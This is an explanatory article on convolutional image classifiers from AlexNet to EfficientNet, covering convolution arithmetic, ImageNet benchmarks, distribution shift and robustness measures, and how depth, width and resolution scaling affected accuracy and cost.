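# Convolutional image classifiers from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and how scaling affected their reliability under distribution shift

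## Image classification, convolution and distribution shift

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "strawberry", "container ship" or a breed of dog. Through most of the 2010s, the dominant tool was the convolutional neural network, a program that computes its output using millions of numbers learned from labelled examples. Researchers made these networks deeper and wider and gave them larger images. On ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, the share of pictures labelled correctly rose from about 57% with AlexNet in 2012 to 84% with EfficientNet-B7 in 2019.

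ImageNet scores measure accuracy on photographs collected in much the same way as the training photographs. Cameras in daily use also produce blurred images and pictures of unfamiliar scenes or of objects outside the ImageNet categories, and accuracy on these can be far lower. ImageNet scores alone cannot show whether enlarging a network makes it less fragile on such pictures or only more accurate on all pictures.

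### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, that makes 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes one score for each category. The scores can take any value, positive or negative, so a final step, the softmax function, converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each score o and divides by the total:

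p_i = exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j)

Softmax converts scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "chicken" into 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, preserving their order. People usually read these percentages as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if answers given with 66% confidence are right about 66% of the time, which only measurement can show.

Training starts from random parameters and a large set of images with known labels. For each image, the procedure computes a loss, most often the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a chicken. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the confidence minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. For the cat picture,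 this gives −0.335 for "cat", +0.245 for "dog" and +0.090 for "chicken", so raising the cat score and lowering the others reduces the loss. The procedure then uses calculus to work out how the loss changes with each parameter in the network, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this for one small batch of images after another, and passes through the whole training set many times.

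This training loop treats a cue that belongs to the object the same way as one that only appears with it in the training photographs. If grass helps to identify cows, the loss falls when the network uses grass.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A network consists of layers, each of which takes a grid of numbers and produces another. In a convolutional layer a small grid of weights, the filter or kernel, slides across the input. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Here a 3×3 filter passes over a 5×5 patch that is dark on the left (1) and bright on the right (5):

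```
input           filter        output
1 1 1 5 5       -1 0 1        0 12 12
1 1 1 5 5       -1 0 1        0 12 12
1 1 1 5 5       -1 0 1        0 12 12
1 1 1 5 5
1 1 1 5 5
```

In the top left position, all nine inputs are 1 and the products sum to 0. One step to the right, the filter's last column lies over the bright region, and each of the filter's three rows contributes −1 + 0 + 5 = 4, for a total of 12. The filter detects vertical edges. The output is 3×3 because a 3×3 window fits into a 5×5 grid at three positions in each direction.

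Engineers used to design such filters by hand, but a convolutional network learns them. In a demonstration in *Dive into Deep Learning*, a two-number filter started with random values and was trained only on examples of input and desired output. After ten updates, its values were 1.05 and −0.92, close to the edge detector (1, −1) that had produced the examples.

A convolution differs in two ways from a general layer that connects every input to every output. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe it as sparse, because only a few inputs contribute to each output, and note that it reuses its parameters, because the same weights apply at every location. A filter that detects a pattern in one corner of an image therefore also detects it in another. This design assumes that the same patterns are useful throughout an image, and it helps as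 long as that is true.

Real layers handle many grids at once, called channels. The input photograph has three channels, one per colour, so a filter applied to it has three 3×3 slices. The layer sums the slices' results into a single output grid. A layer with 64 such filters produces 64 output channels. In layers near the input, some of these may respond to edges and others to textures. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to each number, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without this function, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution.

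Stride is the distance the filter moves between positions. A stride of 2 skips every other position and roughly halves the height and width of the output. Padding adds a border of zeros so the filter can also sit over the image's edge. For an input of side i, a filter of side k, stride s and padding p, Dumoulin and Visin give the output side as (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, with the fraction rounded down. A 224-pixel input with a 3×3 filter, stride 2 and one pixel of padding gives 112. Pooling also shrinks the grid, but it uses a fixed rule instead of learned weights. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small window, so shifting a feature by a pixel often leaves the result unchanged.

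The receptive field of a value in the network is the part of the input image that can affect it. It covers 3×3 pixels after one 3×3 layer, 5×5 after two and 7×7 after three, and strides and pooling make it grow faster. Networks are deep partly for this reason, since a single small filter can cover an edge, but only values several layers later can depend on a whole dog.

### Counting parameters and operations

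Researchers measure the size of a network by two counts. The first is the number of parameters. A layer of 3×3 filters has 3 × 3 × (input channels) × (output channels) weights, and usually one added constant per output channel. The layer that turns three colour channels into 64 therefore has 1,728 weights and 64 constants. If it connected every input number to every output number, it would need about 483 billion weights.

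The other count is FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one image. *cuDNN* (2014), a paper on a software library for neural networks, describes convolution as seven nested loops. The outer four run over the images, the output channels, and the rows and columns of the output. The inner three sum products over the input channels and the filter's height and width. The number of multiplications for one image is therefore the number of weights times the number of output positions. With padding that keeps the output at 224 by 224, the layer above needs about 87 million multiplications, each with an addition. A following layer from 64 channels to 64 has 36,864 weights and needs 1.85 billion multiplications. Some papers count a multiplication and its addition as one operation and others as two, so published figures for the same network can differ by a factor of two.

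Under these formulas, doubling the number of layers of the same kind doubles the parameters and operations. Doubling the number of channels throughout the network roughly quadruples both, because each layer's input and output channels double. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples the operations but does not change the number of convolutional weights.

### ImageNet and its contest

ImageNet is a collection of photographs arranged by WordNet, a dictionary that groups English nouns into a hierarchy of concepts. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Its builders queried image search engines with each concept's synonyms, in several languages, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm that each picture showed the object. Several workers voted on each image,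 and harder categories required more votes. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images from the ImageNet challenge by hand, they found five wrong labels.

The yearly ImageNet contest, ILSVRC, began in 2010 and used a subset of 1,000 categories. The version that became standard in 2012 includes 120 dog breeds and has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images. In most later research, and below, "ImageNet" means this version of the subset.

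Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so a program that answers "apple" is not exactly wrong. The contest therefore allowed five answers per image and counted a success if any of them matched the label. This measure is called top-5 accuracy, while top-1 accuracy counts only the answer with the highest confidence. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, AlexNet's year. By 2017 it was 2.25%, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) records that the organisers then retired the classification contest. Top-1 accuracy, which leaves more room for improvement, became the usual measure.

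### The assumption behind a test score

A network's test score predicts its accuracy on future images if the test images and the future images are random draws from the same distribution, meaning a population of pictures in which each sort of picture has a fixed frequency. A network that labels 80% of the test images correctly should then do about as well on future ones. The score differs from the network's true accuracy only by sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way with 10,000 test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that essentially all experimental evaluation in machine learning assumes that the test data and future data come from the same distribution.

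A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a classifier is later used on. No classifier can withstand every shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped tomorrow while the images stay the same. Performing well on the old data would not help. Anyone claiming that a network is robust therefore has to specify the shift, and the kinds that matter for image classifiers differ considerably.

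Distribution shift can come from deteriorating image quality. A traffic camera's lens, for example, wears and gathers dirt over the years, so its images gradually become less like those in the training set. Researchers imitate such corruption by adding noise, blur, fog, snow or heavy JPEG compression to existing test images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call these shifts synthetic because they come from modifying images, and call shifts between sets of unmodified images natural. Synthetic shifts are easy to define and can be applied to any image, but nobody has a formula for how lighting, viewpoint and choice of scene vary.

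A new collection of ordinary photographs is enough to cause a natural shift. Recht and colleagues recreated ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could, collecting pictures from the same website and period and using the same labelling task on Mechanical Turk. The top-1 accuracy of the network with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new images. Its top-5 accuracy fell only from 96% to 90%, so the apparent size of a drop depends on the measure as well as the network.

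A classifier's accuracy can also change when only the proportions of different kinds of images change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a set of benchmarks built from real applications, reports that a classifier of land use in satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. If four in five images came from the Americas, its accuracy across these two regions would be 50.8%. With the proportions reversed, the same classifier's accuracy would be 37.3%. Because an average can hide poor accuracy on one group, *WILDS* also reports accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

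Other inputs have no correct answer among the classifier's categories. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions an advertising model that was trained before the iPad existed and then not updated. An ImageNet classifier has the same problem with any object outside its 1,000 categories. The softmax divides 100% among those categories, with no option for "none of these", so at best the confidence will be low. Recognising such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection.

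Finally, someone may alter an image on purpose. An adversarial example is a picture changed slightly so that the network mislabels it. The attacker can use the same calculus as in training, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. In one test by Taori and colleagues, each colour value could change by at most 2 on a scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice.

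### More correct answers or a smaller loss

A larger network may classify more shifted images correctly than a smaller one, and it may also lose less of its original accuracy. One can happen without the other, as Taori and colleagues show with two hypothetical models. The first labels 80% of the standard test images correctly and 75% of the shifted ones. The second scores 90% and 76%, so it does slightly better on the shifted images but loses more accuracy.

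The second model is the better choice for the shifted images, where it is one point more accurate. But it loses 14 points under the shift while the first loses 5, which cuts its lead from ten points to one. Taori and colleagues call the first model more robust. They treat standard accuracy as a confounder, because a network that is better at recognising objects in general tends to do better on shifted images too, even without any special resistance to the shift. They therefore measure effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts.

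The size of the drop alone can also be misleading. A program that picks among 1,000 categories at random scores about 0.1% on both sets, so its accuracy doesn't drop.

Real networks do not always behave like the invented pair. On the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, AlexNet's accuracy fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The network that started at 82.9% fell 10.7 points, to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2.

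## AlexNet, VGG and residual networks, 2012 to 2018

Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old when one first won the ImageNet contest, in 2012. Yann LeCun had used them to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, but a network large enough for ImageNet's photographs took too long to train on the computers of the time. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton used graphics cards (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications in parallel. Krizhevsky trained the winning network, AlexNet, on a computer with two GPUs in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). The Computer History Museum released the original 2012 program in March 2025.

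### AlexNet layer by layer

AlexNet has eight layers with learned weights, five convolutional followed by three fully connected. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output numbers. *Dive into Deep Learning* presents AlexNet as a larger version of LeNet, LeCun's five-layer network for reading digits.

AlexNet's first layer slides 96 filters of 11×11 pixels over the photograph with a stride of 4, which gives 96 channels of 55×55 numbers. Max pooling over 3×3 windows with a stride of 2 reduces each channel to 27×27. The second layer applies 256 filters of 5×5, and pooling then reduces each channel to 13×13. The next three layers use 3×3 filters and have no pooling between them. A last pooling step leaves 256 channels of 6×6, or 9,216 numbers. The fully connected layers turn these into 4,096 numbers, then another 4,096, then the 1,000 scores that go into the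 softmax.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives the input as 224 pixels wide, but with an 11-pixel filter and a stride of 4, that yields 54.25 positions instead of 55. In a blog post, Henry (2025) calls 224 a typing error for 227, which fits exactly. Padding the 224-pixel input with two pixels on each side would also give 55.

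The filter sizes determine how many weights each layer holds and how many multiplications it needs for one image. In millions, the counts come to:

| Layer | Filters or links | Weights | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 of 11×11×3 | 0.03 | 105 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 of 5×5×48 | 0.31 | 224 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 of 3×3×256 | 0.88 | 150 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 of 3×3×192 | 0.66 | 112 |
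| Convolution 5 | 256 of 3×3×192 | 0.44 | 75 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 to 4,096 | 37.7 | 38 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 to 4,096 | 16.8 | 17 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Total | | 61.0 | 724 |

AlexNet's convolutional layers contain 4% of its weights but perform 92% of its multiplications, because they reuse each weight at every position. The first fully connected layer alone contains more than 60% of the weights. Removing any one convolutional layer still lowered accuracy, which Krizhevsky and colleagues took as a sign that depth matters.

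Each graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky split AlexNet across two, with half of the channels on each. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, a filter takes input only from the channels on its own card, so the second layer's filters are 48 channels deep although the first layer produces 96. The third layer and the fully connected layers take input from both cards. The split network took five to six days to train, and its top-1 error was 1.7 points lower than that of a one-card version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

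Training speed also depended on the nonlinear function between layers. Older networks mostly used functions such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 3 its slope is only about 0.01, so the weights that produced that input hardly change during training. AlexNet uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which has a slope of 1 for every positive input. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the two in a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The ReLU version reached 25% training error six times faster than the tanh version.

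AlexNet had 61 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, so it could overfit, or partly memorise its training set. One remedy was data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training images. Krizhevsky and colleagues cut random 224×224 patches out of 256×256 images and mirrored half of them, which multiplied the number of distinct training images by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. They also shifted each image's colours at random along the directions in which colours vary most across ImageNet, reasoning that an object stays the same when the brightness and colour of the light change. The colour shifts lowered the top-1 error by more than one percentage point. These augmentations varied position and lighting but did not add noise or blur.

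The other remedy was dropout. During training, each output of the first two fully connected layers had a 50% chance of being set to zero, so no unit could rely on any particular other unit. After training, the network used all units and halved their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

In the 2012 contest, the team's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 16.4% in the list of contest winners above is for a slightly different entry. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports 16.4% for five of the team's networks averaged and 18.2% for a single one. Its comparison leaves out results that relied on outside training data.

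AlexNet has two published sets of error rates on the 2010 contest data. The full paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues reports a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0%, while the abstract on the conference's website reports 39.7% and 18.9%. The abstract in a publication archive also describes a network with 500,000 units and two "globally connected" layers before the last one, whereas the paper describes 650,000 units and three fully connected layers in all. The higher error rates therefore probably come from an earlier version of the text.

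### VGG and the case for small filters

The leading entries of 2013 kept AlexNet's general plan but used smaller filters and strides in the first layer. At Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG), Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman went further, using 3×3 filters almost everywhere. They then varied the depth from 11 to 19 layers while keeping the rest of the design fixed.

Three stacked 3×3 layers have a receptive field of 7×7, the same as one layer with 7×7 filters. If every layer has C input and C output channels, the stack has 3 × 3² × C² = 27C² weights and the single layer has 7² × C² = 49C². With 256 channels, that is 1.77 million against 3.21 million, so the single layer has 81% more weights. The stack also applies a ReLU three times instead of once, which lets it make more complicated distinctions. Because it has fewer weights, the stack cannot reproduce every possible 7×7 filter, but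 Simonyan and Zisserman regard this restriction as a useful way to limit overfitting.

Simonyan and Zisserman tested the benefit of stacking small filters by replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in their 13-layer VGG network with one 5×5 layer. The receptive field stayed the same, but the top-1 error rose by 7 percentage points.

The depth experiments gave smaller differences. With training and test images scaled to 256 pixels on the shorter side, top-1 error was 29.6% with 11 layers, 28.7% with 13, 27.0% with 16 and 27.3% with 19. In another 16-layer version, three layers had 1×1 filters, which combine the channels at one position and ignore its neighbours. Its error was 28.1%, so some of the benefit of the extra layers came from covering a wider area of the image.

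Rescaling each training image to a random size between 256 and 512 pixels, instead of a fixed size of 384, reduced error about as much as adding several of these layers. In Simonyan and Zisserman's tests, it lowered the 16-layer network's error from 26.8% to 25.6% and the 19-layer network's from 26.9% to 25.5%. Local response normalisation, a step in AlexNet that damps a channel when its neighbours are strongly active, had no benefit in their tests, although Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported that it reduced error by 1.4 points.

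Increasing the depth of the VGG network from 11 to 19 layers raised its parameter count only from 133 million to 144 million. Most of the weights are again in the first fully connected layer, which connects the convolutional output of 512 channels of 7×7, or 25,088 values, to 4,096 units. This layer has 103 million weights, three quarters of all parameters in the 16-layer network, VGG-16.

VGG's entry came second in the 2014 contest, with a top-5 error of 7.3%. The winner, at 6.7%, was GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. GoogLeNet applies filters of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) to the same input and stacks the resulting channels. It also shrinks the image early, which saves computation. Both entries averaged the predictions of seven networks. When only a single network was used, VGG had the lower error, at 7.0% against 7.9%. GoogLeNet had about 6.8 million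 parameters (Tan and Le, 2019, *EfficientNet*), a twentieth as many as VGG-16.

### Starting values and batch normalisation

Simonyan and Zisserman trained their 11-layer network first and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones, because they could not simply start the deepest networks from random weights. GoogLeNet had extra classifiers attached to its middle layers, which gave the early layers a more direct training signal.

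The trouble comes from repeated multiplication. If each layer multiplies the size of the numbers passing through it by a factor β, then L layers multiply it by β^L. The corrections that training sends back through the layers scale in the same way. With β = 0.7 and 30 layers, about 0.00002 of the signal remains. With β above 1, the numbers grow exponentially with depth.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out how large the random starting weights should be to avoid this. A value in a convolutional layer is the sum of n products, where n is the filter's area times the number of input channels. If the weights w are independent with mean zero, the variance of that sum is n × Var(w) × E[x²], where E[x²] is the average squared input. ReLU sets the negative half of the inputs to zero, so E[x²] is half the variance of the previous layer's values. Each layer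 therefore multiplies the variance by ½ × n × Var(w). Setting this factor to 1 gives weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n).

For 3×3 filters on 64 channels, n is 576 and the right standard deviation is 0.059. A common choice was 0.01 for every layer. He and colleagues calculated that in a VGG network with ten convolutional layers, this choice makes the training signal about 17,000 times weaker at the second layer. An earlier rule by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio ignored the effect of ReLU, so the signal shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. In the experiment, a 30-layer network did not learn at all with the older rule but did learn with the new one.

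The values passed between layers can drift out of range as training changes the weights, even if the starting weights were well chosen. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales these values at every training step. For each channel, it subtracts the mean of the values in the current batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The layer then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another, so it can give them a different range where that helps.

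A network in use may have to classify a single image, with no batch to average over, so it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each channel, computed from the training images. This can matter under distribution shift. For example, fog lowers the contrast of a photograph and changes the typical values in many channels, but the network still normalises them with constants that suit clear photographs.

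### Residual networks

With better initial weights and batch normalisation, networks of 30 or more layers could begin to learn, but some performed worse than shallower ones. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared two "plain" networks made of VGG-style 3×3 layers. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.94%, and the 34-layer network had 28.54%.

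The 34-layer network had a higher error than the 18-layer one even on the training images, throughout training. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because it would produce a low error on the training images and a high one on new images. Kaiming He and colleagues called the problem degradation. It is odd because the deeper network can do everything the shallower one can. Copying the 18 trained layers and setting the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged would give the same training error, so a solution at least that good exists, but the training procedure fails to find one.

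Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing signals made deep plain networks hard to train. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, and they found that neither the forward nor the backward signals vanished. Training three times as long did not help. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the reason open. Four years later, Tan and Le still gave vanishing signals as the reason deep networks are hard to train, so there was less agreement on the cause than on the remedy.

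The remedy is the skip connection. A plain pair of layers has to compute the desired output H(x) from its input x. In a residual network (ResNet), the pair computes only a correction F(x), and the network adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

Suppose a pair of layers should ideally leave the value 5 unchanged. In a plain network, the weights of both layers must combine in exactly the right way to reproduce 5, and every other value too. A residual network adds the input to the layers' output, so the weights can go to zero and the result is still 0 + 5 = 5. If the best output is 5.2, the layers only have to supply the 0.2. He and colleagues expected that most layers in a deep network should make small changes like this, and that layers learn such changes more easily by adding to the input than by producing the whole output from scratch.

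The skip connection also lets the gradient reach earlier layers even where F′(x) is close to zero, because the derivative of F(x) + x is F′(x) + 1.

Adding the input x takes no weights and almost no computation, so the plain and residual networks could be compared at the same depth, number of channels and number of parameters. At 18 layers the residual network learned faster but was barely more accurate, with a top-1 error of 27.88%. At 34 layers its top-1 error was 25.03%, 3.5 points below the plain network's, and its training error was also lower.

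F(x) and x can be added only if they have the same shape, but the number of channels doubles at some points in the network. He and colleagues tested three versions of the skip connection. The first filled the missing channels with zeros, the second used a learned 1×1 convolution at those points, and the third used learned convolutions on all the skip connections. Their errors were 25.03%, 24.52% and 24.19%, compared with 28.54% for the plain network, so nearly all of the benefit came from the skip connection itself. On CIFAR-10, layer responses were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks, which fits the idea that each layer makes only a small correction.

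He and colleagues used a block with fewer weights, called a bottleneck, in the deepest versions. It receives 256 channels, reduces them to 64 with a 1×1 convolution, applies a 3×3 convolution to those 64, and expands them back to 256 with another 1×1 convolution. The three layers have 16,384 + 36,864 + 16,384 = 69,632 weights. Two ordinary 3×3 layers on 256 channels would have 1.18 million.

| Network | FLOPs (billions) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
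|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 34 layers | 3.6 | 28.54% | 10.02% |
| ResNet-34 | 3.6 | 24.52% | 7.46% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.8 | 22.85% | 6.71% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.6 | 21.75% | 6.05% |
| ResNet-152 | 11.3 | 21.43% | 5.71% |

These errors were measured by averaging each network's predictions over ten patches of the image. ResNet-152 is eight times as deep as the largest VGG network but needs fewer operations than VGG-16, which takes 15.3 billion. Going from 50 to 101 layers lowered the top-1 error by 1.1 points, but the next 51 layers lowered it by only 0.3.

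On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues also trained a network with 1,202 layers. Its training error was below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network. They attributed the worse result to overfitting, since 19.4 million parameters are a lot for 50,000 small images. Skip connections had made very deep networks trainable, but adding layers did not guarantee higher accuracy on new images, even ones from the same source.

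In the 2015 contest, six residual networks averaged together won with a top-5 error of 3.57%. The best single network had an error of 4.49% on the validation images, compared with 5.81% for BN-Inception, a relative of GoogLeNet with batch normalisation. The improvement also carried over to other tasks. When He and colleagues replaced VGG-16 with ResNet-101 in a program that locates objects, the program's score on COCO, a standard test for that task, rose by 28%. They retrained the program for the new task, however, so the result measures how useful the network's features are as a starting point, not how a finished classifier copes with unfamiliar images.

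### Width, groups, reuse and search

In 2016 Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis enlarged ResNets by adding channels instead of layers, in a design they called Wide ResNet. Tan and Le summarise the argument that wider networks tend to pick up finer detail and are easier to train, but that very wide, shallow networks have trouble with higher-level features. When they doubled the channels of ResNet-50, its top-1 accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.7%. By their count, the number of operations rose from 4.1 to 14.7 billion, close to the fourfold increase that doubling the channels implies.

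ResNeXt (2017), by Saining Xie and colleagues, divides a layer's channels into groups, and each filter takes input only from its own group. AlexNet had used two groups because it ran on two graphics cards, whereas ResNeXt used groups to reduce the number of weights. An ordinary 3×3 layer with 128 input and 128 output channels has 147,456 weights. Dividing it into 32 groups of four channels reduces this to 32 × 9 × 4 × 4 = 4,608, which lets the designer add more channels. ResNeXt-101 was still a large network, with 84 million parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 80.9%.

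DenseNet, also from 2017, is a design by Gao Huang and colleagues that gives each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block. It keeps these outputs separate, whereas a ResNet adds them to the outputs of later layers. A feature computed once therefore remains available, and each layer needs to contribute only a few new channels, which reduces the number of parameters. DenseNet-264 has 34 million parameters and an accuracy of 77.9%, almost the same as ResNet-152, which has 60 million parameters.

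SENet, by Jie Hu and colleagues, won the last classification contest, in 2017. It adds a small side network to each block. The side network averages every channel over the whole image, uses those averages to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies the channels by their weights. SENet can thus weight a channel more heavily for one image than for another. The full model had 146 million parameters and an accuracy of 82.7%.

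People had designed the blocks in earlier networks, but for NASNet (2018), Barret Zoph and colleagues used a program to design them. The program proposed a block, trained a network built from it, and used the network's accuracy to choose its next proposals. The best version, NASNet-A, matched SENet's 82.7% accuracy with 89 million parameters and a little over half as many operations. It took images of 331×331 pixels, while AlexNet and VGG had used 224×224.

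GPipe, from later in 2018, is primarily a software library. It splits a network into parts and places each part on a different processor, so the whole network doesn't have to fit in one processor's memory. Yanping Huang and colleagues used it to train a network with 557 million parameters on 480×480-pixel images, reaching 84.3% accuracy. When Tan and Le timed the network on a single processor core, it took 19 seconds to classify one image, compared with about half a second for ResNet-152.

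### Size, cost and accuracy

The table lists these networks. The figures for ResNeXt and every network below it come from Tan and Le, as do the parameter counts and accuracies of GoogLeNet and the ResNets. The operation counts of VGG-16 and the ResNets come from He and colleagues. One multiplication with its addition counts as one operation throughout.

| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Top-1 accuracy |
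|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 61 | 0.7 | 59.3% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 138 | 15.3 | 71.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.8 | not given | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 26 | 3.8 | 76.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 60 | 11.3 | 77.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2017 | 84 | 32 | 80.9% |
| DenseNet-264 | 2017 | 34 | 6.0 | 77.9% |
| SENet | 2018 | 146 | 42 | 82.7% |
| NASNet-A | 2018 | 89 | 24 | 82.7% |
| GPipe | 2018 | 557 | not given | 84.3% |

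Small differences in the last column mean little, because researchers tested in different ways. The figures for AlexNet and VGG-16 are averaged over ten patches per image, while those from Tan and Le use one. The ten-patch averaging probably explains why AlexNet's accuracy is 59.3% here and about 57% elsewhere. ResNet-152 gets 77.8% with one patch, 78.6% with ten, and 80.6% when averaged over several image sizes. GoogLeNet's 74.8% looks too high, because in He and colleagues' comparison its top-5 error over ten patches was 9.15%, hardly better than VGG-16's 9.33%, and VGG-16's top-1 accuracy was only 71.9%.

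The number of parameters is a poor guide to accuracy. AlexNet and ResNet-152 have almost the same number, but AlexNet keeps nearly all of its weights in three layers at the end, and ResNet-152 spreads them over 151 convolutional layers that reuse them across the image. It performs about 16 times as many operations per image and is right far more often. Towards the end of the period, accuracy became expensive. GPipe's network has nine times as many parameters as ResNet-152 and gained 6.5 points. (EfficientNet matched it a year later with 66 million parameters.)

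The training recipe also changed from one generation to the next, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. VGG, unlike AlexNet, was trained on randomly resized images, and the ResNets used batch normalisation and no dropout. Only comparisons within one paper, such as the one between the 34-layer plain and residual networks, come close to changing one thing at a time.

### The human-level claims of 2015

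In February 2015, ten months before they published the residual network, He and colleagues at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet contest's test images in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They compared this with a human error of 5.1% from Russakovsky and colleagues' account of the contest, and wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first result to surpass human performance "on this visual recognition challenge". Besides the new starting values, their networks used a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a learned number instead of setting them to zero. In a 14-layer test network, this variant lowered the top-1 error from 33.8% to 32.6%.

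The margin over the human figure was 0.16 points, and reaching it required averaging the predictions of several networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71%, above the human figure. The human figure is also less certain, because Russakovsky and colleagues checked only 1,500 images by hand. With a sample of that size, an error rate of 5.1% could be off by about 1.1 points in either direction through chance alone. The residual networks' 3.57% error in December was a clearer lead.

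Even that lead was on a task that suits a computer, because many of the categories are dog breeds, and a person who recognises a dog at once may not know its breed. The network had seen roughly 1,300 labelled examples of each category. The comparison did not cover blurred or foggy images, but later studies tested people and networks directly on these. Researchers had also known since 2013 that adversarial examples could fool such networks.

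## EfficientNet and compound scaling, 2019 to 2021

Until 2019, designers mostly enlarged a network in one way at a time. ResNets grew deeper, Wide ResNets grew wider, and some later networks took larger images. Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le at Google developed compound scaling, which increases depth, width and resolution together in fixed proportions. They used it to turn one small network, EfficientNet-B0, into seven larger ones, B1 to B7.

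### Why scaling one dimension saturates

When Tan and Le increased only the depth, only the width or only the resolution of B0, accuracy rose at first but levelled off soon after reaching 80%.

They explain that this happens because the three dimensions depend on each other. Suppose a dog is 150 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph, and each value in the network's last layers has a receptive field 150 pixels wide. If the photograph is enlarged to 448 pixels, the dog is 300 pixels wide and the same receptive field covers only half of its width. Extra layers would widen the receptive field. A sharper image also contains finer patterns, and the network needs more channels to represent them.

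Tan and Le tested whether the benefit of widening a network depends on its depth and image resolution by widening several versions of the same network. With 18 convolutional layers and 224-pixel images, extra width soon stopped helping. With 36 layers and 299-pixel images, widening gave much higher accuracy for the same number of operations.

### The compound scaling rule

Since operations grow with depth and with the squares of width and resolution, multiplying depth by d, width by w and resolution by r multiplies the FLOPs by d × w² × r². Tan and Le set the three factors with a single number φ:

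d = α^φ, w = β^φ, r = γ^φ, with α × β² × γ² ≈ 2

Substituting these into the formula for FLOPs gives (α × β² × γ²)^φ, or about 2^φ. Each increase of φ by 1 roughly doubles the computation, and the constants α, β and γ determine how the increase is divided among depth, width and resolution. All three must be at least 1, so no dimension shrinks.

Tan and Le found the constants by setting φ to 1 and trying different combinations on B0. The best were α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15, which they kept for all the larger networks. They acknowledged that a search around a large network could find better constants, but it would take far more compute.

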